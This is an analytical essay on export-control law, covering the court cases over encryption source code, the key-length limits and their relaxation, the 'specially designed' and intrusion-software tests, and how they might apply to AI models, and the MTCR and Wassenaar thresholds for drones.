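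The majority was right that Bernstein used source code to express ideas, though Nelson was probably right that most people use it simply to encrypt data. The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The judges did not hold that all software is expressive, and they expressed no opinion on object code. Much of their reasoning concerned the licensing rule's lack of deadlines, standards and court review, which a better-drafted rule could have included.

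Peter Junger taught a course in Ohio on computers and the law, and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might have to keep foreign students out of the class. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is now called a "deemed export". In 1997 the Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed a licence. It also cleared a printed chapter of his textbook, but said an electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled code.

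In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court said the code's function matters later, when judges weigh the government's reasons for a restriction. National security can outweigh free speech, it wrote, but the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The court did not say whether the encryption rules met that standard.

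The rules kept changing before any court could settle the question. An appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997, after the transfer to the Commerce Department. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew its 1999 opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The best-known ruling that code is speech is therefore not binding precedent. The government then loosened the rules again, and in April 2000 both appeals courts returned their cases to the trial courts. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, in litigation that continued into 2003, but no appeals court ruled on that challenge.

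The principle sometimes gives little protection. In *Universal v Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did. The cases make it hard for the US government to require open-ended permission for publishing source code, but leave it considerable room to restrict what code does. They offer very little guidance on files that nobody reads as text, such as model weights. Lawyers returned to free-speech arguments after the June 2026 export order.

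### What a 56-bit limit measures

While the lawsuits went on, the government relied increasingly on a parameter test based on key length, the number of binary digits (bits) in the key. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. An attacker with no better method has to try them one by one and will on average find the right one about halfway through. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys.

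The 56-bit figure came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine built to break DES. The machine cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possibilities.

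| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

These times shrink as hardware improves. If the search speed that a given sum of money buys doubles every 18 months, a key of fixed length loses one bit of protection in that time. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key. At that rate, after 24 years, in about 2022, a machine of the same price would try every 56-bit key in 12 seconds.

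Officials could raise an outdated limit on key length, but the bigger difficulty was that no key length separates civilian needs from military ones. Calibre works fairly well as a limit for guns because hunters have little use for very large ones. A bank, however, needs encryption that even a well-funded criminal can't break, and such encryption is likely to defeat an intelligence agency too. A longer key also puts almost no extra burden on the user, so exporters had only a legal reason to stay under the limit.

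### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Bill Clinton ordered officials to move most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), which took effect on 30 December, kept cryptographic items on the munitions list only if they were specifically designed or modified for military applications. This test replaced the earlier one of whether software could keep information secret. The department said the transfer did not decontrol any of the items.

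*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), controlled encryption more strictly than other dual-use software. It made no exception for publicly available programs or for products that foreigners could already get elsewhere. The bureau justified this by the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", whatever ideas the code might also convey. As in Karn's case, the rule controlled source code on a disk but not the same code in print. The bureau reserved the right, however, to restrict print that a scanner could read.

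Key length now served as a measure of a product's danger and determined how hard it was to export. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. The government used permission to export 56-bit products to bargain for a worldwide system of key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority obtain the readable text of a message without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A company that committed to developing or marketing key-recovery products could meanwhile export 56-bit products without recovery for up to two years. It had to submit a business plan, and the bureau renewed its permission every six months if the company was meeting the plan's milestones.

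The plan did not last the full two years. In September 1998, two months after the demonstration against DES, the government announced that it would drop the business plans. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed most 56-bit products to be exported to all but seven countries after a technical review. It also allowed exports with keys of any length to favoured users, including foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, in approved countries, insurers, medical users and online merchants. Banks had received similar treatment a few months earlier.

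These exceptions replaced a single numerical limit with many judgements about users. A merchant could use strong encryption to take an order but not to carry messages between customers. A foreign hospital could qualify, but a foreign military hospital or drug manufacturer could not. Someone had to check who the customers were and how they used the software, which worked equally well for all of them.

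The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, removed most of the distinctions. After a technical review, companies could export encryption with any key length to any non-government user outside the embargoed countries. They could also export retail products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence to export other products to them. A company could start shipping to non-government customers 30 days after the bureau received a complete review request, unless the bureau objected.

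Programmers who published source code without charging royalties no longer needed a review. They only had to e-mail the bureau the code or its web address by the time they posted it. The bureau also specified that posting code for anyone to download would not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited user. Bernstein and Junger had been fighting for years over almost exactly this kind of publication. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the e-mail requirement for published code that uses standard cryptography.

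### Why the government gave way

Accounts of why the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption usually give four causes: foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, American companies were losing sales, the government was losing in court, and online trade could not grow without encryption. All four applied in the same few years, so it is hard to measure the effect of each.

Banks, insurers and merchants got strong encryption before private individuals did, although individuals needed privacy no less. Online trade and lost sales best explain this order. The foreign supply of encryption had no formal weight in the 1996 rules or in Karn's case, but it mattered commercially. In the 2000 rule, the bureau mentioned companies' fears that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and other chosen countries, and promised that American exporters would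 not be at a disadvantage.

The lawsuits best explain the treatment of source code. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit's decision, and companies selling finished products gained little directly from free publication. However, the bureau said instead that the change partly took account of open-source software development, and some companies depended on open-source code by then. The timing also fits other explanations, because the government had already relaxed controls in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled for a plaintiff.

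On the public evidence, commercial interests were probably the main reason the government relaxed its encryption controls overall, and the courts probably made the exemption for published code broader than it would otherwise have been. A fuller answer would need the government's own estimate of what the controls were achieving. Clinton said in his order that the facts about foreign availability could not be discussed publicly without revealing classified information.

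### The rule today

Encryption is still a controlled dual-use technology. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the current EU list, whose encryption entries follow the Wassenaar list, as the American and British ones do. These entries are in Category 5, Part 2, "information security".

The entry still covers symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, if the key is longer than 56 bits. Asymmetric encryption, which uses two related keys, has separate limits, such as 512 bits for methods that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. For three families of newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, the entry gives no key length and instead lists the mathematical problems they are based on. Common symmetric systems now use 128 or 256 bits, so nearly every serious product exceeds the 56-bit limit, and whether a product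 is controlled depends mostly on the exclusions.

One exclusion depends on the item's primary function. The entry covers items whose primary function is information security, communication, networking, computing or data storage, so the exclusion is narrower than the exemption people often describe, for anything whose main purpose is not encryption. An industrial sewing machine that uses encryption to receive stitching patterns stays outside the entry, because its primary function is not on that list and the encryption supports the sewing. If the encryption supports a side function, such as video calls with a repair technician, the machine comes under the entry only if the built-in encryption component would be covered by itself. Separate exclusions cover encryption for purposes such as banking, digital signatures and checking passwords.

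The mass-market exclusion, called the Cryptography Note, matters more to ordinary users. It releases products that meet these conditions:

- The public can buy them without restriction from retail stock, including online.
- The user cannot easily change the encryption.
- The user can install them without substantial help from the supplier.
- The exporter will give the authorities technical details on request.

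The product must also interest a wide range of people or businesses, and buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. In 2000 the American version of this exclusion stopped at 64 bits, but the current one has no limit on key length. A messaging program in an app store can therefore use 256-bit keys without needing a licence, while a system with the same keys that a supplier customises for one ministry probably needs one. Distinguishing products by how they are sold is practical, because a government cannot keep a product from foreign armies while it is on general sale, but it can still watch a supplier that builds something for a particular customer.

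The EU controls also exclude software in the public domain, which anyone may copy and pass on. The list still covers specialised encryption products, equipment for quantum key distribution (a way of exchanging keys using quantum physics), and tools for defeating encryption or extracting data from a locked device. Military cryptography remains on the munitions list, and American companies still need a licence to sell some high-end network encryption to many foreign governments.

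For consumer products, the export-control system is now mostly a formality. Companies work out which entry applies, keep technical descriptions, sometimes file reports, and then export. The system works better for specialised products, because officials can see those sales and refuse some of them without interfering with ordinary e-mail. It is hard to judge how much security this brings, because governments publish little about the sales they stop. The policy failed in its original aim of keeping strong encryption away from foreign intelligence targets, although it may have delayed the spread for some years.

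The delay also made the web less secure. To comply with the old limits, American companies had shipped deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and engineers left support for it in web software after the limits were lifted. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using those weak keys, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them.

The controls on codebreaking tools avoid this problem by using a design test instead of key length. They apply to equipment designed or modified to defeat encryption. The EU list uses a similar test for hacking software.

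## Items "specially designed" for a weapon, and the case of hacking software

A missile has too many parts for a control list to name them all. A typical entry lists the missile and a few important components, then adds any other part "specially designed" for the missile. Since October 2013, the American dual-use rules have defined this phrase through a two-stage procedure called catch and release. ITAR uses nearly the same definition.

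### Catch and release

The catch in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in a list entry. It also covers any part, accessory or software, however ordinary, for use in or with a listed item.

BIS illustrates the first half with a garage door opener. One list entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. An opener sends a coded signal, so somebody could connect one to a bomb, but the entry doesn't cover it because its range is short and its coding is fairly simple. The entry would cover a device with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps.

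The second stage releases parts, accessories and software that the catch covered unnecessarily. A part needs to meet only one of these conditions:

- Officials have formally decided that it does not warrant control.
- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- An unlisted or lightly controlled product already in production uses the same part or an equivalent one.
- Its maker developed it for controlled products and also for unlisted or lightly controlled ones.
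- Its maker developed it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- Its maker developed it only for unlisted or lightly controlled products.

One part of a missile might be a hinge that unfolds the fins after launch and has no other use. Another might be a pressure sensor that its maker also sells for pickup trucks.

| Question | Fin hinge | Pressure sensor |
|---|---|---|
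| Is it a part for use in a listed item? | Yes, so the catch covers it | Yes, so the catch covers it |
| Is it a simple fastener or similar item? | No | No |
| Does an ordinary product in production use the same part? | No | Yes, the truck |
| Do documents show that its maker developed it for general or civilian use? | No | No need to ask |
| Result | Specially designed | Not specially designed |

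The sensor qualifies for release even if engineers first developed it for the missile, because the original design intent doesn't matter once an ordinary product uses the part, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). The two versions of the part must match closely, however. A fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft keeps this release if engineers reshape it to fit a military aircraft, but loses it if they also change its fuel flow.

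The last three conditions in the list depend on what the maker knew during development. The maker must prove this with documents from that time, such as contracts, patent applications or marketing plans, or these releases do not apply. The American design test thus contains a kind of purpose test, but it concerns the maker's purpose when developing the part, whereas the chemical treaty's test depends on the purpose of whoever holds the chemical now. The maker's purpose is easier to check because the evidence stays the same when the part changes hands, but the test does not consider the buyer's plans. A missile factory may need the sensor as badly as the hinge, and a government that wants to stop that sale has to use a catch-all control.

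The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses a similar phrase without the procedure. Its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* apply safeguards and export controls to a "trigger list", which includes equipment "especially designed or prepared" for work such as separating uranium isotopes. The group relies mainly on technical descriptions of each kind of equipment, which it has to revise as the technology develops. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, circulated one such revision of the section on isotope separation.

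The suppliers had more trouble with components. In a text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each government agreed that sales of component parts should not defeat the purpose of the list, and promised to keep looking for "a workable definition" of such parts. The American rules avoid that problem by first covering every part and then exempting most of the harmless ones. Technical descriptions are easier to apply at a border, but they omit whatever the drafters did not think of, as Iraq's purchases of unlisted equipment showed.

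### What "required" means

Export controls also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as drawings, formulae and manuals. This information generally needs a licence only if it is "required", which here means only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance.

The American definition of "required" gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With methods A, B and C, a factory can make a version that runs at 399 MHz at most, and adding methods D and E lets it make the controlled version. Only D and E are "required", even though the factory uses all five. General knowledge of how to make the product can therefore be shared freely, and officials can concentrate on the methods that bring it up to the controlled speed.

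### The closest thing to a listed cyber weapon

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". The drafters wanted to curb exports of surveillance products such as FinFisher, according to Just Security. FinFisher's parent company marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware covertly by exploiting flaws in software updates.

Intrusion software has to meet two conditions. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path to make it run instructions from outside. The definition covers much spyware and many exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw.

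Wassenaar placed controls on equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It also controlled technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. In a police surveillance system, for example, the tools that agents use to plant a program on a suspect's phone and send it commands would need a licence, but the program itself would not.

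This arrangement was meant to let researchers exchange the samples of malicious software they need to study, and to keep travellers with infected laptops from carrying a controlled item across the border. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items...*, agreed with this aim but argued that the wording failed to achieve it. The definition described techniques that are common in harmless software. Microsoft's Detours library, for instance, diverts programs from their normal path so that engineers can patch, monitor and debug them. BlackIce, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in a similar way.

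They also pointed out that security researchers share not only samples but tools that automate the search for flaws and the writing of exploits, which was the class of software under control. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, because surveillance depends on it. That control would have fitted FinFisher better, but it would have left out software that destroys data or disables machines.

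### The American draft and its repair

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed American rules to carry out the agreement. The rules would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Proposes Significant New Export Controls on Cybersecurity* (2015). Lawfare's *Proposed U.S. Export Controls* (2015) reported that officials would by default refuse licences for items that had or supported "zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's vendor does not yet know about.

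The draft rules alarmed the people who find and report software flaws. An American researcher who finds a flaw in a German company's program has to explain it to the company, and often prove it with a working exploit. The EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, objected that the draft seemed to control exploits themselves, although Wassenaar did not require this and the British rules did not do it. Google expected to need thousands of licences, "maybe even tens of thousands", according to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*, because the rules could cover its internal e-mails about flaws. Google (2015) asked for a simple flowchart showing when a licence was necessary, but said that only Wassenaar's members could fix the scope of the controls.

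BIS received almost 300 comments on the draft, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the entries were too broad, technically inaccurate and a burden on legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. BIS had published answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) complained that the draft was still too broad and ambiguous. The United States dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

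The members agreed three main changes in December 2017. They replaced the loose references to operating and communicating with intrusion software with the phrase "command and control", and they excluded software limited to basic updates. The change that mattered most to researchers exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for getting it fixed, and cyber incident response means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange and the role of the recipient, so the same technical note can be exempt if sent to a vendor's repair team but controlled if sent to somebody else.

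The United States adopted the controls in a rule published in October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). A broad exception lets exporters ship to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover the most heavily embargoed countries. In a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia, it also excludes most government users and many private ones. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies get easier treatment, much as they did under the encryption rules of 1998.

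An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against an information system without the owner's permission. This condition was necessary because professional testers break into their clients' networks with the same kinds of tools that criminals use. The difference between a test and a crime is the owner's consent, which nobody can establish by examining the tool.

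The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) interpret the entries narrowly. The entries do not cover exploits, scanners that find flaws without exploiting them, or testing tools not designed to avoid detection. Published software falls outside the dual-use rules. A tester who runs software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network is not exporting it. Much commercial testing software still comes under the encryption entries because it also encrypts data or cracks passwords, and military exploits may come under ITAR.

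The remaining control mostly covers specialised tools that companies build for breaking into computers and sell to sensitive customers. A design test suits these tools because their makers have to state a tool's purpose in order to sell it. The test is harder to apply when a product that people buy for something else can also write exploits.

### Algorithms, training data and trained models

Military AI is the easy case. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) argues that software for identifying targets, guiding weapons or authorising strikes is unlikely to count as a commercial product separate from the weapon it serves. Model weights and training data may then be controlled technical data, especially if they reflect the performance of a listed weapon. An engineer who helps a foreign customer fit such a system into a weapon may also need permission to do so, even if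 the engineer sends no files.

For other AI systems, exporters have to work out how terms written for machinery apply. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann considers each component of a model separately. An exporter may have to treat a component as software, which is controlled if it was specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a listed item, or as technology, which is controlled only if it counts as "required". Some governments apply both terms more strictly than others.

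Basic learning algorithms are usually not controlled, even if the finished model is, because they have so many applications that they are rarely "required" for a weapon. They correspond to methods A, B and C in the 400 MHz example.

Training data can be general-purpose or prepared for a military use. A million unsorted photographs of the sea have no particular military purpose. If someone selects the pictures of warships, labels each by class and adds versions with smoke and bad weather, those choices show what the model is meant to do. Brockmann argues that this growing "intentionality" can help an exporter decide whether the data or the resulting model enables a controlled function. Arms producers often leave such evidence when they label their own data or commission a private set. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, leaves similar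 evidence in the choice of examples and the scores that developers try to improve.

Brockmann acknowledges that the method has limits. Some models are off-the-shelf products built for a wide variety of uses, but military or security systems can still incorporate them. Controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Even where the law is clear, customs officers do not see files sent over the internet, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may also not realise that they are exporters.

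Brockmann suggests that governments publish their interpretations of the two terms and say which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. They could also list particular technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make them easier to classify. These steps would help most with systems built for an identifiable task.

### A warship detector and a general coding model

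Suppose a defence company trains a model to pick out warships in images from a missile's camera. The catch covers the model as software for use with a listed weapon. None of the releases is likely to apply, because no civilian product uses the model, and the contracts and labelled images show what the company was trying to build. Starting from a free image-recognition model would make little difference. The free model remains uncontrolled, but the additional training serves the same function as methods D and E.

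The result could change if the missile maker bought ship-recognition software that another company already sold to civilian ports. Unmodified, that software could qualify for the release that covers items in ordinary production. If the missile maker retrained the software to tell one navy's frigates from another's, it would lose that release because its performance would no longer match the civilian version's.

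Suppose another developer trains a general model to write and repair programs, among many other tasks. A model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find security flaws, and general models can now write exploits too. Finding flaws does not bring the model under the intrusion-software entry, just as it does not bring a scanner under it. Writing exploits is a harder case, because the entry covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software. The garage door opener is only a partial precedent, because it stays outside its entry partly because it would make a poor detonator, whereas a strong coding model may be very good at writing exploits.

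Even so, the general model probably does not count as "specially designed". The properties that let it write an exploit also let it fix a payroll program, so it is hard to call them "peculiarly" responsible for intrusion. If officials disagreed, the developer could still claim the release for general-purpose software or the one for mixed uses, if it had kept the right documents. And if it had published the weights for anyone to download, the dual-use rules would normally not apply at all.

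The best argument for controlling the model relies on those same documents. They might show that the developer gave the model thousands of exploit-writing exercises, tracked its scores and used the results to sell it to security teams. A developer that advertised this ability could hardly claim to licensing officials that it was accidental. The catch does not require intrusion to be a product's only or main function. The entry also covers software "modified" for the purpose, which fairly describes a model given extra training on exploits.

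This argument is persuasive for a separate security edition that a developer has fine-tuned to write exploits, since it closely resembles a commercial testing tool. It is weaker for a single model that serves everyone. The release for mixed uses is meant for products with both controlled and ordinary applications, and many security customers mainly want to find flaws in their own code. Krell, a security practitioner quoted in SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools*, describes this as ordinary code review that teams across the industry do with AI models every day.

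Accepting the argument for general models would also produce odd results. A model that its developer had trained and advertised for security work would need a licence, while a model that had become equally good at writing exploits through ordinary programming would not, even though an attacker could use either. Developers would have a reason to keep fewer records and avoid the word "security" in their marketing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different approach to Anthropic's models. Its letter named the models themselves, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and did not rely on a list entry.

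## Drones: range and payload as the measure of a weapon

A parameter test ignores what the maker intended, so it avoids the odd results of a design test. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) defines its strictest category, for drones as well as missiles, by a range of at least 300 km and a payload of at least 500 kg. These thresholds became harder to maintain as governments wanted to sell very large drones that exceeded them and armies learned to fight with very small ones that fell far below them.

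### Where 300 km and 500 kg came from

The regime's founders wanted to keep nuclear weapons off missiles. Gormley and Speier, a former Pentagon official who helped negotiate the regime, explain in *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2003) that 500 kg was the minimum weight expected of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon, and 300 km was the relevant distance in the most compact regions where anyone might use one. The figures therefore reflect the weight of a new nuclear power's first warhead and the distance to its nearest enemy, not how much harm an aircraft could do with ordinary explosives.

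Category I covers complete missiles and drones that reach both figures, along with their major subsystems. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these items, and they rule out exporting the factories that make them. Category II includes missiles and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload, as well as many components and materials, and members decide on those exports case by case.

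The regime added the lighter systems in 1993 because a chemical or biological weapon can weigh much less than a nuclear one. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) also puts a drone in Category II, whatever its range, if it has a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres and can fly itself or fly beyond the operator's sight. A farmer's crop-spraying drone can meet that description, although the chemical treaty's design test does not cover crop sprayers.

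### Exchanging fuel for payload

An aircraft's range depends partly on its payload. Within the maximum take-off weight, an operator can carry more cargo by loading less fuel, so members must take account of the trade-off between range and payload.

Take an invented drone that a brochure describes as carrying 400 kg for 600 km. On those figures it belongs in Category II. Suppose it weighs 1,300 kg empty and can take off at 2,000 kg, which leaves 700 kg to divide between fuel and payload. At a steady speed and efficiency, range follows a standard formula:

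range = k × ln(take-off weight ÷ weight with the tanks empty)

The logarithm appears because an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. The brochure's figures give a k of about 3,700 km, and the other rows are calculated from that value.

| Payload | Fuel | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kg | 300 kg | 600 km |
| 500 kg | 200 kg | 390 km |
| 550 kg | 150 kg | 290 km |

With 100 kg less fuel, the drone carries 500 kg for 390 km and crosses into Category I. It would stay in Category II if its frame or cargo bay could not hold 500 kg, so classifying it requires engineering drawings as well as arithmetic. Gormley and Speier give a real example that was nearly as close to the Category I threshold. India was about to export the Lakshya, a target drone that analysts thought could carry about 450 kg for 600 km.

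The annex defines range and payload in ways that prevent some obvious evasions. Range means the one-way distance a drone can fly on full tanks, in still air and at its most fuel-efficient speed, so a drone that can patrol 200 km from its base and return has a range of at least 400 km. This holds even if the operator would lose radio contact long before the fuel ran out. Payload includes cameras and other mission equipment as well as bombs.

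The weak point of this test is that the exporting government alone determines a system's range, as members stated when they defined range and payload in 2002. No inspectorate exists to correct a lenient estimate.

### Missile figures applied to aircraft

The regime's original entry for pilotless aircraft covered cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. That made sense in 1987, because a cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies into its target, and armed drones that return to base barely existed. As a result, the American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven armed drone that can circle for many hours, ended up in the same category as a ballistic missile. Crewed aircraft stayed outside the regime, even though a fighter such as the F-16 can carry several tonnes, including a nuclear bomb.

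The 300 km range figure did little to distinguish between drones, so their classification depended mostly on payload. Gormley and Speier cite a count of more than 600 types in production by 2003, nearly 80 per cent of which could fly over 300 km one way.

In March 2018 the United States proposed adding a third figure, speed. Drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h, other than cruise missiles, would receive Category II treatment. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, argued that slow drones posed little nuclear threat, and that refusing to sell them left the market to suppliers outside the regime who were less careful about their customers. Members discussed the proposal at nine formal meetings over more than two years, but the regime changes its rules only by consensus, and some members would not agree.

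In July 2020 the United States acted alone, without changing the text. Ford argued that evidence can overcome a presumption, as it can the presumption of innocence, and that the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government. The United States would now treat the presumption as overcome for drones slower than 800 km/h. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, the change covered the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone.

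Ford is right that a strong presumption of denial is not a ban. Britain, for example, had been flying American-made Reapers since 2007. But waiving the presumption in advance for a whole class of aircraft comes close to amending the rules, which the other members had not agreed to do.

Speed is also a doubtful measure of danger. It matters for nuclear delivery because a slow aircraft is easier to shoot down before it arrives with its single warhead, but for biological weapons a slower aircraft may be more dangerous. Gormley and Speier argue that an aircraft in steady, level flight can release an agent along a line and contaminate at least ten times the area that a ballistic missile could. They add that some airborne radars are designed to filter out slow targets near the ground. The 2020 policy addressed this with a purpose test, under which officials would still refuse any sale they judged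 to be for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

Ford blamed the regime's problems on fixed technical figures that had become outdated as technology advanced, a complaint critics also make about training-compute thresholds for AI. The 2020 remedy was nonetheless another fixed figure, which remained the main American test for five years.

In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* reports that officials now consider each sale under the general US policy on conventional arms transfers. The change built on an approach both parties had accepted, since the Biden administration had kept the 2020 policy.

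The official reasons were largely commercial. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an unnamed official who wanted the United States to become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. The department also told Congress that missile controls had to keep up with the growing use of drones in war.

Horowitz (2017) made a better case for the same step eight years earlier. Horowitz argued that advanced armed drones were spreading anyway, many of them from China, and that if the regime claimed to control them but visibly failed, it risked losing authority over missiles too. Treating drones like crewed aircraft would protect the part of the regime that still worked. The comparison fits the Reaper well, because it uses a runway, returns after a mission and needs a trained crew on the ground. A country that can buy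 F-16s also gains no new way to deliver a nuclear weapon by buying Reapers.

Schörnig (2017), in *Preserve Past Achievements!*, warned against weakening the regime before governments had a broader one to replace it. Arms transfer policy is a weak substitute because each government writes its own and can change it at will. The Washington Institute (2025) supported the new approach but said it was unclear whether the administration would set principles on which drones it would sell and to whom. There is also a risk that if one member reads the presumption loosely to sell an aircraft, another will do the same to sell a missile.

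Others thought the change did not go far enough. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* called for the United States to supply chosen partners with more capable missiles as well as drones, and to fundamentally reassess the presumption against missile exports. On that view, spreading these weapons is part of the purpose, so better range and payload thresholds would not settle the disagreement.

The policy changes have affected exports more slowly than the announcements suggest. In November 2020 the United States notified Congress of planned sales of MQ-9B drones, a newer version of the Reaper, to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati sale stalled. India signed a contract for 31 MQ-9Bs in October 2024, with deliveries due around the end of the decade. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the latest change cleared the way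 for more than 100 MQ-9s that Saudi Arabia had requested that spring. Filling a request of that size takes years, so it is too early to judge the 2025 policy by deliveries.

Some of the competition came from Turkey, a member of the regime. Its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, can fly far more than 300 km but carries only about 150 kg. That is below the payload limit, which was chosen for a nuclear warhead, so the TB2 belongs in Category II, where the presumption of denial doesn't apply. Turkey sold it to dozens of countries, and even with that small payload it destroyed tanks and air-defence systems in several wars.

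### Endurance, gusts and line of sight

Drones too small for the missile regime may still come under the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list, which uses different criteria because it focuses on conventional military advantage. In 2003, its entry covered any drone, apart from model aircraft, that could navigate by itself or be controlled beyond the operator's direct vision. As small drones became common, members narrowed the entry by adding endurance thresholds.

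The American version is entry 9A012, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) printed in full that January. It covered a non-military drone designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural vision, meaning unaided sight, if the drone could also do one of two things:

- stay up for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more
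- stay up for an hour or longer, whatever the wind

A drone with long endurance can watch a road or a trench, and if it also tolerates gusts, an army can rely on it in bad weather.

The first drone in the table, the Mavic 3, is a camera quadcopter from the Chinese company DJI. It weighs less than a kilogram, and both armies in Ukraine have used Mavics heavily. The second is a typical first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into its target. Builders assemble FPV drones from parts, so the figures for this one are approximate.

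| Measure | Threshold | Mavic 3, as advertised | Typical FPV attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR range | 300 km | 30 km | 10 to 20 km |
| MTCR payload for Category I | 500 kg | Under 1 kg | 1 to 3 kg |
| MTCR spraying system | Over 20 litres | None | None |
| 9A012 endurance, January 2026 | 30 minutes with gust tolerance, or 1 hour | 46 minutes | Usually under 30 minutes |
| 9A012 gust tolerance, January 2026 | 46.3 km/h | 43.2 km/h | Depends on the build |

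The Mavic is far below the missile regime's range and payload figures. On the endurance test, its advertised flight time passes the 30-minute threshold, but its advertised wind limit is about 3 km/h below the gust figure, so these numbers would have kept it out of the main entry. That margin is small, and the advertised wind limit may differ from a laboratory measurement of gusts. Most other commercial drones were controlled, according to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe.

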